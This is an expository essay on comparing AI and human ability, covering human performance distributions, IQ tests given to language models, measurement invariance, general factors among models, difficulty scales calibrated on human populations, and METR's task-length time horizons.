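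The ratios for temperature and IQ mean little, because neither IQ nor the everyday temperature scales have a true zero. On a modern IQ scale, people three standard deviations below and above average score 55 and 145, a ratio of 2.6. If the scale had an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same people would score 200 and 800, a ratio of 4. The figures for pulse and the high jump don't have this problem, so the book is better evidence about bodies and simple tasks than about intelligence.

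Stephenson made a similar objection. On an intelligence test that some 400 students took each year at University College London, scores near the extremes were 50 and 400, an eightfold difference. Students had limited time for each question, and he thought a longer exam with more questions would widen the gap further. With a wide enough range of people, the ratio could reach the hundreds. He still admired the book, and agreed that people's abilities are closer together than we tend to imagine. Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, disputes an earlier step in Wechsler's argument, the treatment of intelligence as a capacity. Wechsler traced that word to the volume of a container.

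People differ far more in how much they produce. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. He noted that this was a much larger difference than in how fast people run a mile or speak. The publication rates roughly followed a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms formed a bell curve. Most researchers published little, and a few published a great deal.

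An essay by an ecologist, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, describes one of Shockley's explanations. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write well enough, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the changes that a journal demands. If p₁ is the chance of getting past the first hurdle, p₂ the second and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to their product:

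output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at each of the eight steps produces 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as much. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of separate influences, so the model also explains the log-normal shape. It also implies that a scientist who almost always fails at one step will publish almost nothing, whatever their other strengths.

Readers of the essay proposed other causes. Scientists who succeed early get more money and better collaborators, which help them succeed again, so a small initial advantage can grow even if the difference in ability doesn't. Colleagues can also divide the hurdles between them. A fiftyfold gap in papers is still a real gap in output, but these are good reasons not to treat it as a fiftyfold gap in talent.

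### Heavy tails and their critics

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) argues that output is generally even more unequal than a bell curve would allow. The study covered 198 samples totalling 633,263 people, including researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and compared how well a bell curve and a power law fitted each sample. In a power law, the share of people above a level x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant. If α is 2, raising the level tenfold makes people above it a hundred times rarer, whatever the starting level.

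Their largest study covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields and counted each person's articles in the field's five leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009. The power law fitted better than the bell curve in every field. This is strong evidence against a bell curve for publication counts, but the study didn't test Shockley's log-normal curve. The data also exclude researchers who had no articles in those journals.

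Under a power law, the distance from T to G depends heavily on the choice of G. With α = 2, the median person produces 1.4 times the minimum, a 1-in-1,000 performer 32 times, and the best of 8 billion about 89,000 times. Replacing the 1-in-1,000 performer with the best in the world makes the distance from T to G almost 3,000 times as long. On the IQ scale, the same change roughly doubles it, from 46 points to 95.

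Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) reply in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme skew may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. They propose seven criteria for a measure that can reveal how job performance is distributed, including that it should reflect behaviour and that it should combine several behaviours. A count of articles in five leading journals is an outcome of behaviour and depends partly on editors and luck.

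Counts of rare successes can be skewed even among identical people. If every researcher has the same steady chance of publishing a leading article and averages one per decade, about 37% will publish none in a given decade and 8% will publish three or more. But such luck can't account for Shockley's fiftyfold gaps, because only about one researcher in 9 million would publish ten or more.

Supervisors' ratings have the opposite weakness. O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded them because employers often tell raters to follow a bell curve. They also cite advice to adjust or remove the figures of an employee who sells far more than everyone else. A scale from 1 to 5 also can't show that one person does ten times as much as another. In the dissertation *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, Chambers (2016) found that managers' ratings fitted a bell curve best, while objective measures fitted an exponential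 curve, which has a long upper tail. The dispute therefore seems to be at least partly about which measure should count as performance.

Wechsler's narrow ranges of ability and Shockley's wide ranges of output can both be right. Wechsler himself thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this leads to vast differences in what they produce. Shockley's model lets us estimate how large the differences in output could be. Suppose each of the eight abilities has a twofold range by Wechsler's method and follows a log-normal curve. If the abilities are unrelated, few people are very good or very bad at all eight, and output has about a sevenfold range (2 to the power √8). If they are perfectly correlated, the range is 2⁸, or 256-fold. A moderate correlation of about 0.43 between each pair gives a fiftyfold range, even if nobody is extraordinary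 in any one ability.

Multiplying the abilities also changes R. If the top human is 50% better than the typical person on each of the eight abilities and the model is 25% better, the model is halfway from T to G on any one ability, and R is 0.5. The model's output is about 6 times the typical person's, while the top human's is nearly 26 times, so R for output is only 0.2.

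## Giving language models human intelligence tests

An IQ test seems to supply everything needed for R. Its publisher has tested a large sample of people, which puts the typical person at 100 and a 1-in-1,000 top human at 146, so a researcher only has to give a model the same questions. Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, tried this with ChatGPT in 2023 and described it in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. He used the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), which has six verbal subtests and five nonverbal ones. ChatGPT took five of the verbal subtests in writing: vocabulary, general knowledge, arithmetic, everyday comprehension and similarities (such as how Harry Potter and Bugs Bunny are alike). Roivainen left out the sixth, in which people repeat strings of digits, because he thought ChatGPT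 had nothing like the short-term memory it tests. He left out the nonverbal subtests because ChatGPT could not see or handle the test materials.

Roivainen estimated ChatGPT's verbal IQ at 155. The test was standardised on a sample of 2,450 people, which can directly support scores only up to about 150. Verbal and overall IQ are highly correlated in that sample, and Roivainen inferred that ChatGPT "appears to be very intelligent by any human standards". He then asked it for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. The answer is Sebastian, but ChatGPT replied that it didn't know which Sebastian he was referring to.

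### Adapting the test

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models a much larger part of the fourth edition, the WAIS-IV, which groups its subtests into four indexes.

| Index | Subtests the models took | Subtests left out |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Similarities, Vocabulary, Information, Comprehension | None |
| Working memory | Digit Span, Arithmetic, Letter-Number Sequencing | None |
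| Perceptual reasoning | Matrix Reasoning, Visual Puzzles, Figure Weights, Picture Completion | Block Design |
| Processing speed | None | Symbol Search, Coding, Cancellation |

Block Design requires the test taker to arrange real cubes, and the test's rules allow Figure Weights to replace it. The researchers saw no way to give the models the speed subtests and still make a valid comparison with people. The models have no full-scale IQ because calculating it requires a speed index.

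The researchers turned each question into a prompt using the instructions in the test manual, including phrases such as "Listen", to which some models replied that they were listening. They gave the perceptual subtests only to the six models that accept images. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers. They used the norms for people aged 25 to 29 to convert the raw points for each subtest into a scaled score, which has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The scaled scores were then converted to index scores on the usual IQ scale.

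Changing the format can change what a subtest measures. A person taking Digit Span hears the digits once and has to remember them, while a model can refer back to them in its prompt. A perfect score is therefore a much smaller achievement for the model.

GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all leading models at the time, scored between 136 and 145 on verbal comprehension and between 145 and 150 on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 and the other three scored between 50 and 58, below the first percentile. Only about 0.2% of people in the standardisation sample had such a large gap between their verbal and perceptual scores.

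### Words and pictures

These results are now mostly of historical interest. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues wrote new questions and gave them to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. One set of 39 algebra problems came in two forms with the same equations. The picture form shows balanced scales holding coloured shapes, and the text form describes the scales in words. In an easy example, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, and the model has to choose what balances one yellow triangle.

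Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the problems when they were given in words but only 28% when they were given as pictures, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% in both forms. The researchers attribute the gap to an "architectural bias" toward language, but the newest model they tested has no gap on these problems. They also describe progress in spotting what is missing from a picture as largely stagnant, although accuracy rose from 53% to 80% over the six models. Because the test had only 49 such pictures, the true accuracy behind the 80% figure could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

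No people answered the new questions, and the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash as their reference point instead. The results show how quickly the models improved, but they don't include a T or a G.

A study that appeared in 2026 tested older models against human norms. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-4, a set of IQ tests first published in 1996. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. No model correctly counted the shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern. Microsoft's Bing Chat scored up to 132 in its "creative" mode and lower in its other two modes, although all three used the same underlying model, which is one reason a description of A needs to include the settings.

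A model may do better on a visual problem without generating images. On the mental-imagery tasks in *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 scored above the human baseline, and most other models scored below it. When o3 could generate images as it worked, its score fell to about the human level.

### Published and unpublished puzzles

Most of the recent headlines about the IQ of AI come from TrackingAI, a website that regularly gives models an online test by the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 visual puzzles, a 25-minute time limit and scores from 85 to 145, according to Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*. A model that reads only text can take it only if somebody describes the patterns in words. Whoever writes the description solves part of the puzzle by picking out the features that matter, such as the number or shading of the shapes.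 In Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), which uses TrackingAI's data, the top ten models all worked from text, and versions given the images ranked lower.

By April 2026 this difference had disappeared among the top-scoring models. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that the image-reading version of GPT-5.4 Pro tied for first place with a score of 145. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives 150, but Mensa Norway's scale ends at 145, so that figure must come from some other conversion.

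Anyone can find the puzzles online, so they may have been in the models' training data. Because of this problem, called leakage or contamination, a model may repeat a memorized answer rather than work it out. TrackingAI therefore also uses an offline test that nobody has put on the internet. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that GPT-4o scored 95 on the published puzzles and 64 on the offline ones. A short conference paper, *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025), found that the best models in September 2025 scored about 140 on the published test and 125 on the offline one. By early 2026, according to the news site Aigazine, a model had reached the 98th percentile on an offline test, an IQ of about 131. The best score two years earlier was 92.

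Jaš suspects leakage partly because older models do relatively well on the published puzzles, whereas nearly all the top scores on the offline test come from recent models. This is plausible, but the offline test might also just be harder, or have a different conversion to IQ. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give both sets of puzzles to the same people. The offline scores do show that leakage can't explain all of the progress, since they rose steeply as well. (Jaš also extended the trend on the published test to an IQ of 170 by September 2026, which a test that stops at 145 cannot show.)

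Keeping the questions secret doesn't remove the effect of practice. A model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, while most of the people whose scores set the norms had not.

### What scores predict in people

Roivainen inferred high intelligence from a high verbal score, which would be reasonable if the test-taker were a person. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor of intelligence, now usually called the g factor. Human scores also predict academic success, job performance, health and longevity, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025).

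Suppose verbal and perceptual scores have a correlation of 0.6 among people. Someone with a verbal score of 145 is 45 points above average, so the best guess for their perceptual score is 0.6 × 45 = 27 points above average, or 127. The standard deviation around that guess is 15 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 12, so if scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of such people will score within 12 points of 127. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a verbal score of 145 and a perceptual score of 81, which is 46 points, or nearly four standard deviations, below the guess.

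The guess fails because the correlation describes differences between people, nearly all of whom learned to see long before they learned to read, unlike a model that learned mostly from text. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* says that success on these puzzles correlates with a wider ability at best "in one species".

### Measurement invariance

Before psychometricians compare the scores of two groups, they should check for measurement invariance, which means that the same score represents the same ability in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI, write the condition as

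F(X | ξ = y, group) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the underlying ability and F is the probability distribution of the answers. Once we know someone's ability, learning which group they belong to should tell us nothing more about how they will answer. In a simple linear version, the score on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is the score to expect at an ability of zero, λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on ability, and εᵢ is random error. Leakage raises αᵢ for models but not for people. If it adds the equivalent of 15 IQ points, a model with the ability of a person at 125 will score 140. Poor eyesight does the opposite, by lowering αᵢ on every question with a picture.

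A weaker form of invariance requires only the λᵢ to be the same in both groups. A given gap in score then represents the same gap in ability between two models as between two people. But R depends on the distance from a model to a person, so it requires the αᵢ to match as well.

Researchers have mostly used personality tests to check whether human tests are valid for language models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* was an early example. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that when Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard questionnaire, the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits found in people, even where the usual check of a questionnaire's consistency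 gave good results. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some of the correlations were negative.

These failures are only indirect evidence about IQ tests. A model can agree that it is talkative without being talkative, but it can't consistently choose the right answers to new puzzles without some way of solving them. Still, the WAIS results show signs of the same problem. Gemini Nano, a small model, could repeat nine digits in order, which only 17.5% of people in their late twenties can do. It could repeat only three in reverse order, which nearly all of them can do. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in the standardisation sample had such a large difference between the two scores.

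### A general factor among models

Researchers need scores from many models to estimate αᵢ and λᵢ for models, just as they need scores from many people to estimate them for people. With enough models, they can also check whether models have their own general factor, using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that would explain the correlations among many tests. A test's loading is its correlation with such a variable, and the average squared loading is the share of the differences in scores, or variance, that the variable explains.

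Burnell and colleagues were among the first to try this, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they used 29 models and found separate factors for language modelling and reasoning, among others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They report that a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance on 12 tests, with an average loading of 0.81. A single factor didn't fit the data well, so they added a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing.

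Newer samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a general factor among 19 models, but scores on a coding benchmark and a test of hard general knowledge were almost unrelated (correlation 0.04). Some of that paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

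There is good evidence that models which do well on one text benchmark tend to do well on others, but the cause may have little to do with g. Among children aged 5 to 15, height, vocabulary and running speed are all correlated because all three increase with age. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the amount of computing power used in training could similarly explain the correlations between models' scores. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether they found signs of general intelligence or of "achievement", meaning what a model has learned.

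A general factor among models also wouldn't justify using human norms. If every model lost 60 points on visual questions because it processed images poorly, the correlations between visual and verbal scores would stay the same. In the 2024 WAIS study, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded that the pattern of positive correlations failed once they included perceptual reasoning. But the scores in their table give a correlation of about 0.5 between verbal and perceptual scores across the six models, and almost no correlation between working memory and perceptual scores. Six models, most of them near the top or bottom of the scale, can't settle whether the pattern holds. The study does show that the models' perceptual scores were far lower than their other scores, which is a difference in αᵢ.

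### The case for and against IQ tests

David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo made the best-known argument against giving IQ tests to machines in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), a reply to a psychologist who had challenged AI researchers to test their programs this way. They thought IQ tests were better than contests in chess or quiz shows, but pointed out that fairly simple programs could already pass some IQ tests. The tests also rely on assumptions about the test-taker that don't hold for machines. They preferred tests derived from a mathematical definition of what is being measured. Sühr and colleagues also want new tests for AI, and compare a language model's IQ score to the reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot's arm.

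Galatzer-Levy and colleagues defend human tests as a starting point for finding out what models are good and bad at. In 2024, for example, the WAIS showed that models with excellent verbal scores could barely interpret a picture. They also warn that a model may solve a task by different means from a person.

The strongest defence of giving language models human intelligence tests is that a score can simply describe performance. A model could solve as many new puzzles as a person at the 98th percentile even if the model and the person had no ability in common. Most people want more than this from an IQ score, but describing performance doesn't require measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same ability in both groups.

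Exact scores can be unreliable even as descriptions of performance. Sühr and colleagues cite work in which researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks from scratch. The models kept nearly the same ranking on the new versions, but their accuracy changed considerably. Rankings can therefore be more reliable than the distances used to calculate R.

### From an IQ figure to R

If T is 100 and G is a 1-in-1,000 performer at 146, the scores in this section give the following values of R.

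| Model and test | Score | Position | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, WAIS working memory (2024) | 150 | Above G | 1.08 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WAIS perceptual reasoning (2024) | 50 | Below T | 1.08 |
| Best models in Abdelkarim's study, text | 125 | Between T and G | 0.54 |
| Best models in Abdelkarim's study, visual | 103 | Between T and G | 0.06 |
| Best models, published puzzles (September 2025) | 140 | Between T and G | 0.86 |
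| Best models, offline puzzles (September 2025) | 125 | Between T and G | 0.54 |
| Best model, offline puzzles (early 2026) | 131 | Between T and G | 0.66 |

GPT-4 Turbo's two rows have the same R, although one score is above T and the other is below it. Their average would be exactly 100, the score of a typical person, so it would misrepresent both results.

The offline puzzles give the most useful recent figure. If the 98th percentile is right, the model was above the typical person and below a 1-in-1,000 performer, so its R on those puzzles was below 1 on any scale that ranks performers in the same order. The exact value of 0.66 also depends on assuming a bell curve. Neither result can be taken as R for intelligence in general, because nobody has shown that these puzzles measure the same ability in models as in people.

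The best models now reach the published test's maximum score of 145, as would a person who performs at the 1-in-1,000 level, so the test can no longer measure where these models rank.

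## Scales built from how hard tasks are for people

Some researchers avoid the ceiling of an IQ test by grading tasks by how hard they are for people, using either the share of people who succeed or the time people need. They then find the hardest grade a model can manage. They can extend the scale by adding harder tasks, but to calculate R they still have to place the typical person and the top human on it.

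### Grading a question on 18 scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduce ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They object to average benchmark scores because an average depends on both the model and the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems, but a user can't tell from that score whether the model will solve any particular problem, even a very easy one.

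ADeLe begins with 18 rubrics, or written instructions for grading a question. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs. The other two cover atypicality and volume, which can make any question harder. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume is how much work it takes. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 and beyond, with three sample questions for each level.

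The same question can get very different levels on different scales. In a classic puzzle about false beliefs, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Volume needs its own scale because a tester can make a question harder by making it longer, without requiring more ability. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A tester who marks all ten as one question might conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic.

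Grading thousands of questions on 18 scales would take people a very long time, so a language model applies the rubrics. It graded 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its grades agreed well with those of human graders. The model under test then answers the questions. For each ability, the researchers plot its success rate against the questions' level and fit a curve, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that solves 62% of level-3 reasoning questions and 35% of level-4 ones has a reasoning ability of about 3.4.

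The 18 results form an ability profile, which can explain failures as well as predict them. For example, suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though the other three are higher than the task requires.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models this way. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering were better at logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding other minds. Many benchmarks required abilities their designers hadn't meant to test, or lacked questions at some levels. The levels also predicted which new questions a model would get right, and did so better than systems trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is good evidence that the levels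 capture part of what makes questions hard for models.

The models in the study included OpenAI's o1 and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, so their profiles are now mostly of historical interest. The profiles also don't include T or G. We can tell from a reasoning ability of 3.4 which questions a model can solve, but not how many people could solve them.

### From levels to the world's population

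Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, try to supply the missing human reference points. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. Each extra level divides the number of successful people by B. The original ADeLe levels roughly assume a base of 10, so 1 person in 10 can solve a level-1 question, 1 in 100 a level-2 question and 1 in 10,000 a level-4 question.

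The paper also uses a second formula:

L = log_B(√B / p) = ½ − log_B(p)

This adds half a level to every question. At base 10, level 4 then means about 1 person in 3,200, and a question that everybody can solve is at level 0.5 rather than 0. The extra half level cancels out of R if we use the same formula for all three points, but mixing the formulas changes the number of people who succeed by a factor of about 3.

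To estimate p, the researchers collected questions with known human success rates from five sources and removed those that need a picture.

| Source | Who answered | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in reading, mathematics and science |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9 to 14 in dozens of countries | 300 in mathematics and science |
| ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests | Large online samples with an average age of about 25, and two small student groups | 25 |
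| UK Biobank, a British health study | 168,415 people aged 40 to 69 | 13, with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 people in Britain and the United States | 401 |

None of these groups represents the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to adjust the success rates. For example, one PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his steps, and pupils have to use it to calculate his walking speed. 19% of them succeeded. The researchers gave the models the question, this success rate and a description of the pupils, and asked for the chance that a randomly chosen human in 2025 would answer correctly. Five language models answered 27 differently worded versions of each prompt.

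"A randomly chosen human" can be of any age or state of health, and could even be a baby, so the median of this population is well below the median adult on most written questions. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including everyone may set a human level that is easier for AI to reach.

### How good are the estimates?

Nobody knows what share of the world's population could answer any of these questions, so the researchers tested the method on a smaller extrapolation with a known answer. They gave the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample. A simple alternative is to use the subgroup's rate as the estimate.

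| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, three of the five had larger errors than the unadjusted rates, and all five were worse at identifying which questions were harder. This comparison is rough because the unadjusted TIMSS figures average over more countries than the language models' trial covered, but the TIMSS results show little sign that the adjustment helps. Results on PISA were in between, with errors of 8.7 to 11.2 points and correlations of 0.76 to 0.83.

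Romero and colleagues found that the TIMSS results depended on the country. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They see this as a useful measure of cultural distance and expect better models to reduce the problem. But most people live outside Western and English-speaking countries, so the method is least reliable for much of the population it is meant to describe.

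The step from a full sample to the whole world is harder to check, and the language models' estimates of its size vary widely. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual success rates by an average of 9 percentage points, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. The paper calls these differences errors, although some difference is expected because most people are not schoolchildren. If 60% of pupils solve a question and each model's estimate is lower than that by its average difference, DeepSeek v3.1's estimate for the world is 51% and the other models' estimates are about 16%. These correspond to levels 0.29 and 0.80 on the base-10 scale.

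### What a level-4 question means

Romero and colleagues used these estimates to check whether each rubric level is ten times as rare as the one below. For each ability, they kept only the questions on which no other ability had a higher level. They then averaged the estimated difficulty of the questions at each level and fitted a straight line through the averages. If the line has slope m, each level is 10^m times as rare as the one below, so the base of the scale is 10^m.

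The bases differ widely. Volume has a base of about 32, attention 17, knowledge 5.1 and comprehension 1.60. The comprehension figure comes from the appendix. The paper's text rounds it to 1, which would mean that level-4 questions are no harder than level-1 questions.

How many people can solve a level-4 question depends on both the base and the fitted line's starting height, or intercept, which differs from line to line. The last column below takes into account the intercepts given in the appendix, assuming the fit used the formula with the extra half level.

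| Ability | Fitted base | Success at level 4, from the base alone | Success at level 4, with the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Attention | 17.19 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 21 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 71 |

These corrections can change the answer to our question. Suppose a model has a knowledge level of 4 and G is a 1-in-1,000 performer. At base 10, the model ranks as 1 in 10,000 and R is 1.37. With the fitted base, it ranks as 1 in 670 and R falls to 0.93. With the intercept, it ranks as 1 in 1,400 and R rises to 1.05.

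The figures for the highest levels are mostly extrapolation, because each line is fitted to at most five averages and tests for schoolchildren don't include questions that only one person in a million can answer. Guessing also limits the level of a multiple-choice question, however hard it is. If a question has four options and everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, at least 25% of people will get it right, so its level at base 10 can't be above 0.60. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple-choice, which may be one reason some of the fitted bases are so low.

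The rubrics may also match human difficulty poorly. If the question about Sally's marble is at level 4, a base of 10 implies that only 1 person in 10,000 can answer it, yet most five-year-olds can. The line Romero and colleagues fitted for understanding other minds sloped downward, so the questions at higher levels were apparently easier for people. They attribute this to too few questions at levels 3 and 4.

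They conclude that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. This agrees with the general impression that language models have a great deal of knowledge, but it depends on the bases, which in turn depend on language models' guesses about the world.

### An answer built into the scale

The formula gives levels to questions. To give levels to people, we have to assume that anyone who can solve a question can also solve all the easier ones. The best half of the population can then solve every question that at least 50% of people can solve, so the median person is at −log₁₀(0.5), or 0.30. A 1-in-1,000 performer is at 3, and the best of 8 billion people is at about 9.9. Someone who can solve only what everybody can solve is at 0, and so is a model that can't solve anything.

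A model below the typical person can therefore be at most 0.30 levels below T, while even the 1-in-1,000 performer is 2.70 levels above T.

| The model performs like | Level | R if G is 1 in 1,000 | R if G is the best of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete failure | 0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Someone who just makes the top 10% | 1 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| A 1-in-1,000 performer | 3 | 1 | 0.28 |
| A one-in-a-million performer | 6 | 2.11 | 0.59 |

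Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't help, because it multiplies all three levels by the same number and leaves R unchanged. The problem is that the scale is based on how many people can do at least as well. That number halves once between total failure and the median, from 8 billion to 4 billion, and about 32 more times between the median and the best person alive.

We could just as reasonably count how many people do no better. On that scale, a model that performs like someone in the bottom 1 in 1,000 is nine times as far from the typical person as someone in the top 1 in 1,000 is. The same model has an R of 0.11 on the population scale and exactly 1 on an IQ scale, so for a model below T, R depends mainly on how someone chose to define the levels.

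The assumption about hard and easy questions is also doubtful, especially for knowledge. Perhaps one person in 10 million can name the head teacher of a particular village school. That puts the question at an extremely high level, but the people who can answer it are mostly ordinary villagers, who may know nothing about chemistry. The scale could also understate how unusual a language model's knowledge is. A model might know the rare facts that specialists know in medicine, law and archaeology. If each fact is known to 1 person in 10,000, the scale would place the model at level 4, even though hardly anyone knows all of them.

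The population scale is more useful for a model above the median, where it at least measures how rare the model's performance would be among people.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

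METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how it works. Several software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid times of this kind and uses an expert's figure. Each model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve:

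ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, α depends on how capable the model is and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

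| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

For comparison, GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes. The two horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 imply that each doubling of task length reduces its odds of success by about a third. Because this decline is gradual, small changes in its success rate on long tasks can move its 50% horizon by many hours. The task set also has too few sufficiently long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

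### Why a time horizon gives no R

The people whose times METR uses are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are far more skilled at these tasks than typical adults, who can't write software and would fail most of the tasks however long they had, but they are not the world's best programmers. METR uses their times to mark the scale, but it doesn't place any group of people on the scale the way it places models.

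It isn't obvious how to measure a person's horizon, because it depends on the time limit, which someone would have to choose. A programmer with a one-hour limit would fail most two-hour tasks, but might finish nearly all of them in a month. An exceptional programmer might also complete the same tasks as an ordinary professional in a third of the time. That would be a large difference at work, but it wouldn't show in success rates unless the time limit were tight.

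Even if we knew the horizons of T and G, we would still have to choose whether to measure the distance between them as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the typical person (T) has a horizon of 3 minutes, the model 30 minutes and the top human (G) 5 hours. In minutes, the model is 27 above T and G is 297 above T, so R is 0.09. On a logarithmic scale, R is 0.5, because the model's horizon is ten times T's and G's is a hundred times T's, and a factor of ten is half as far as a factor of a hundred.

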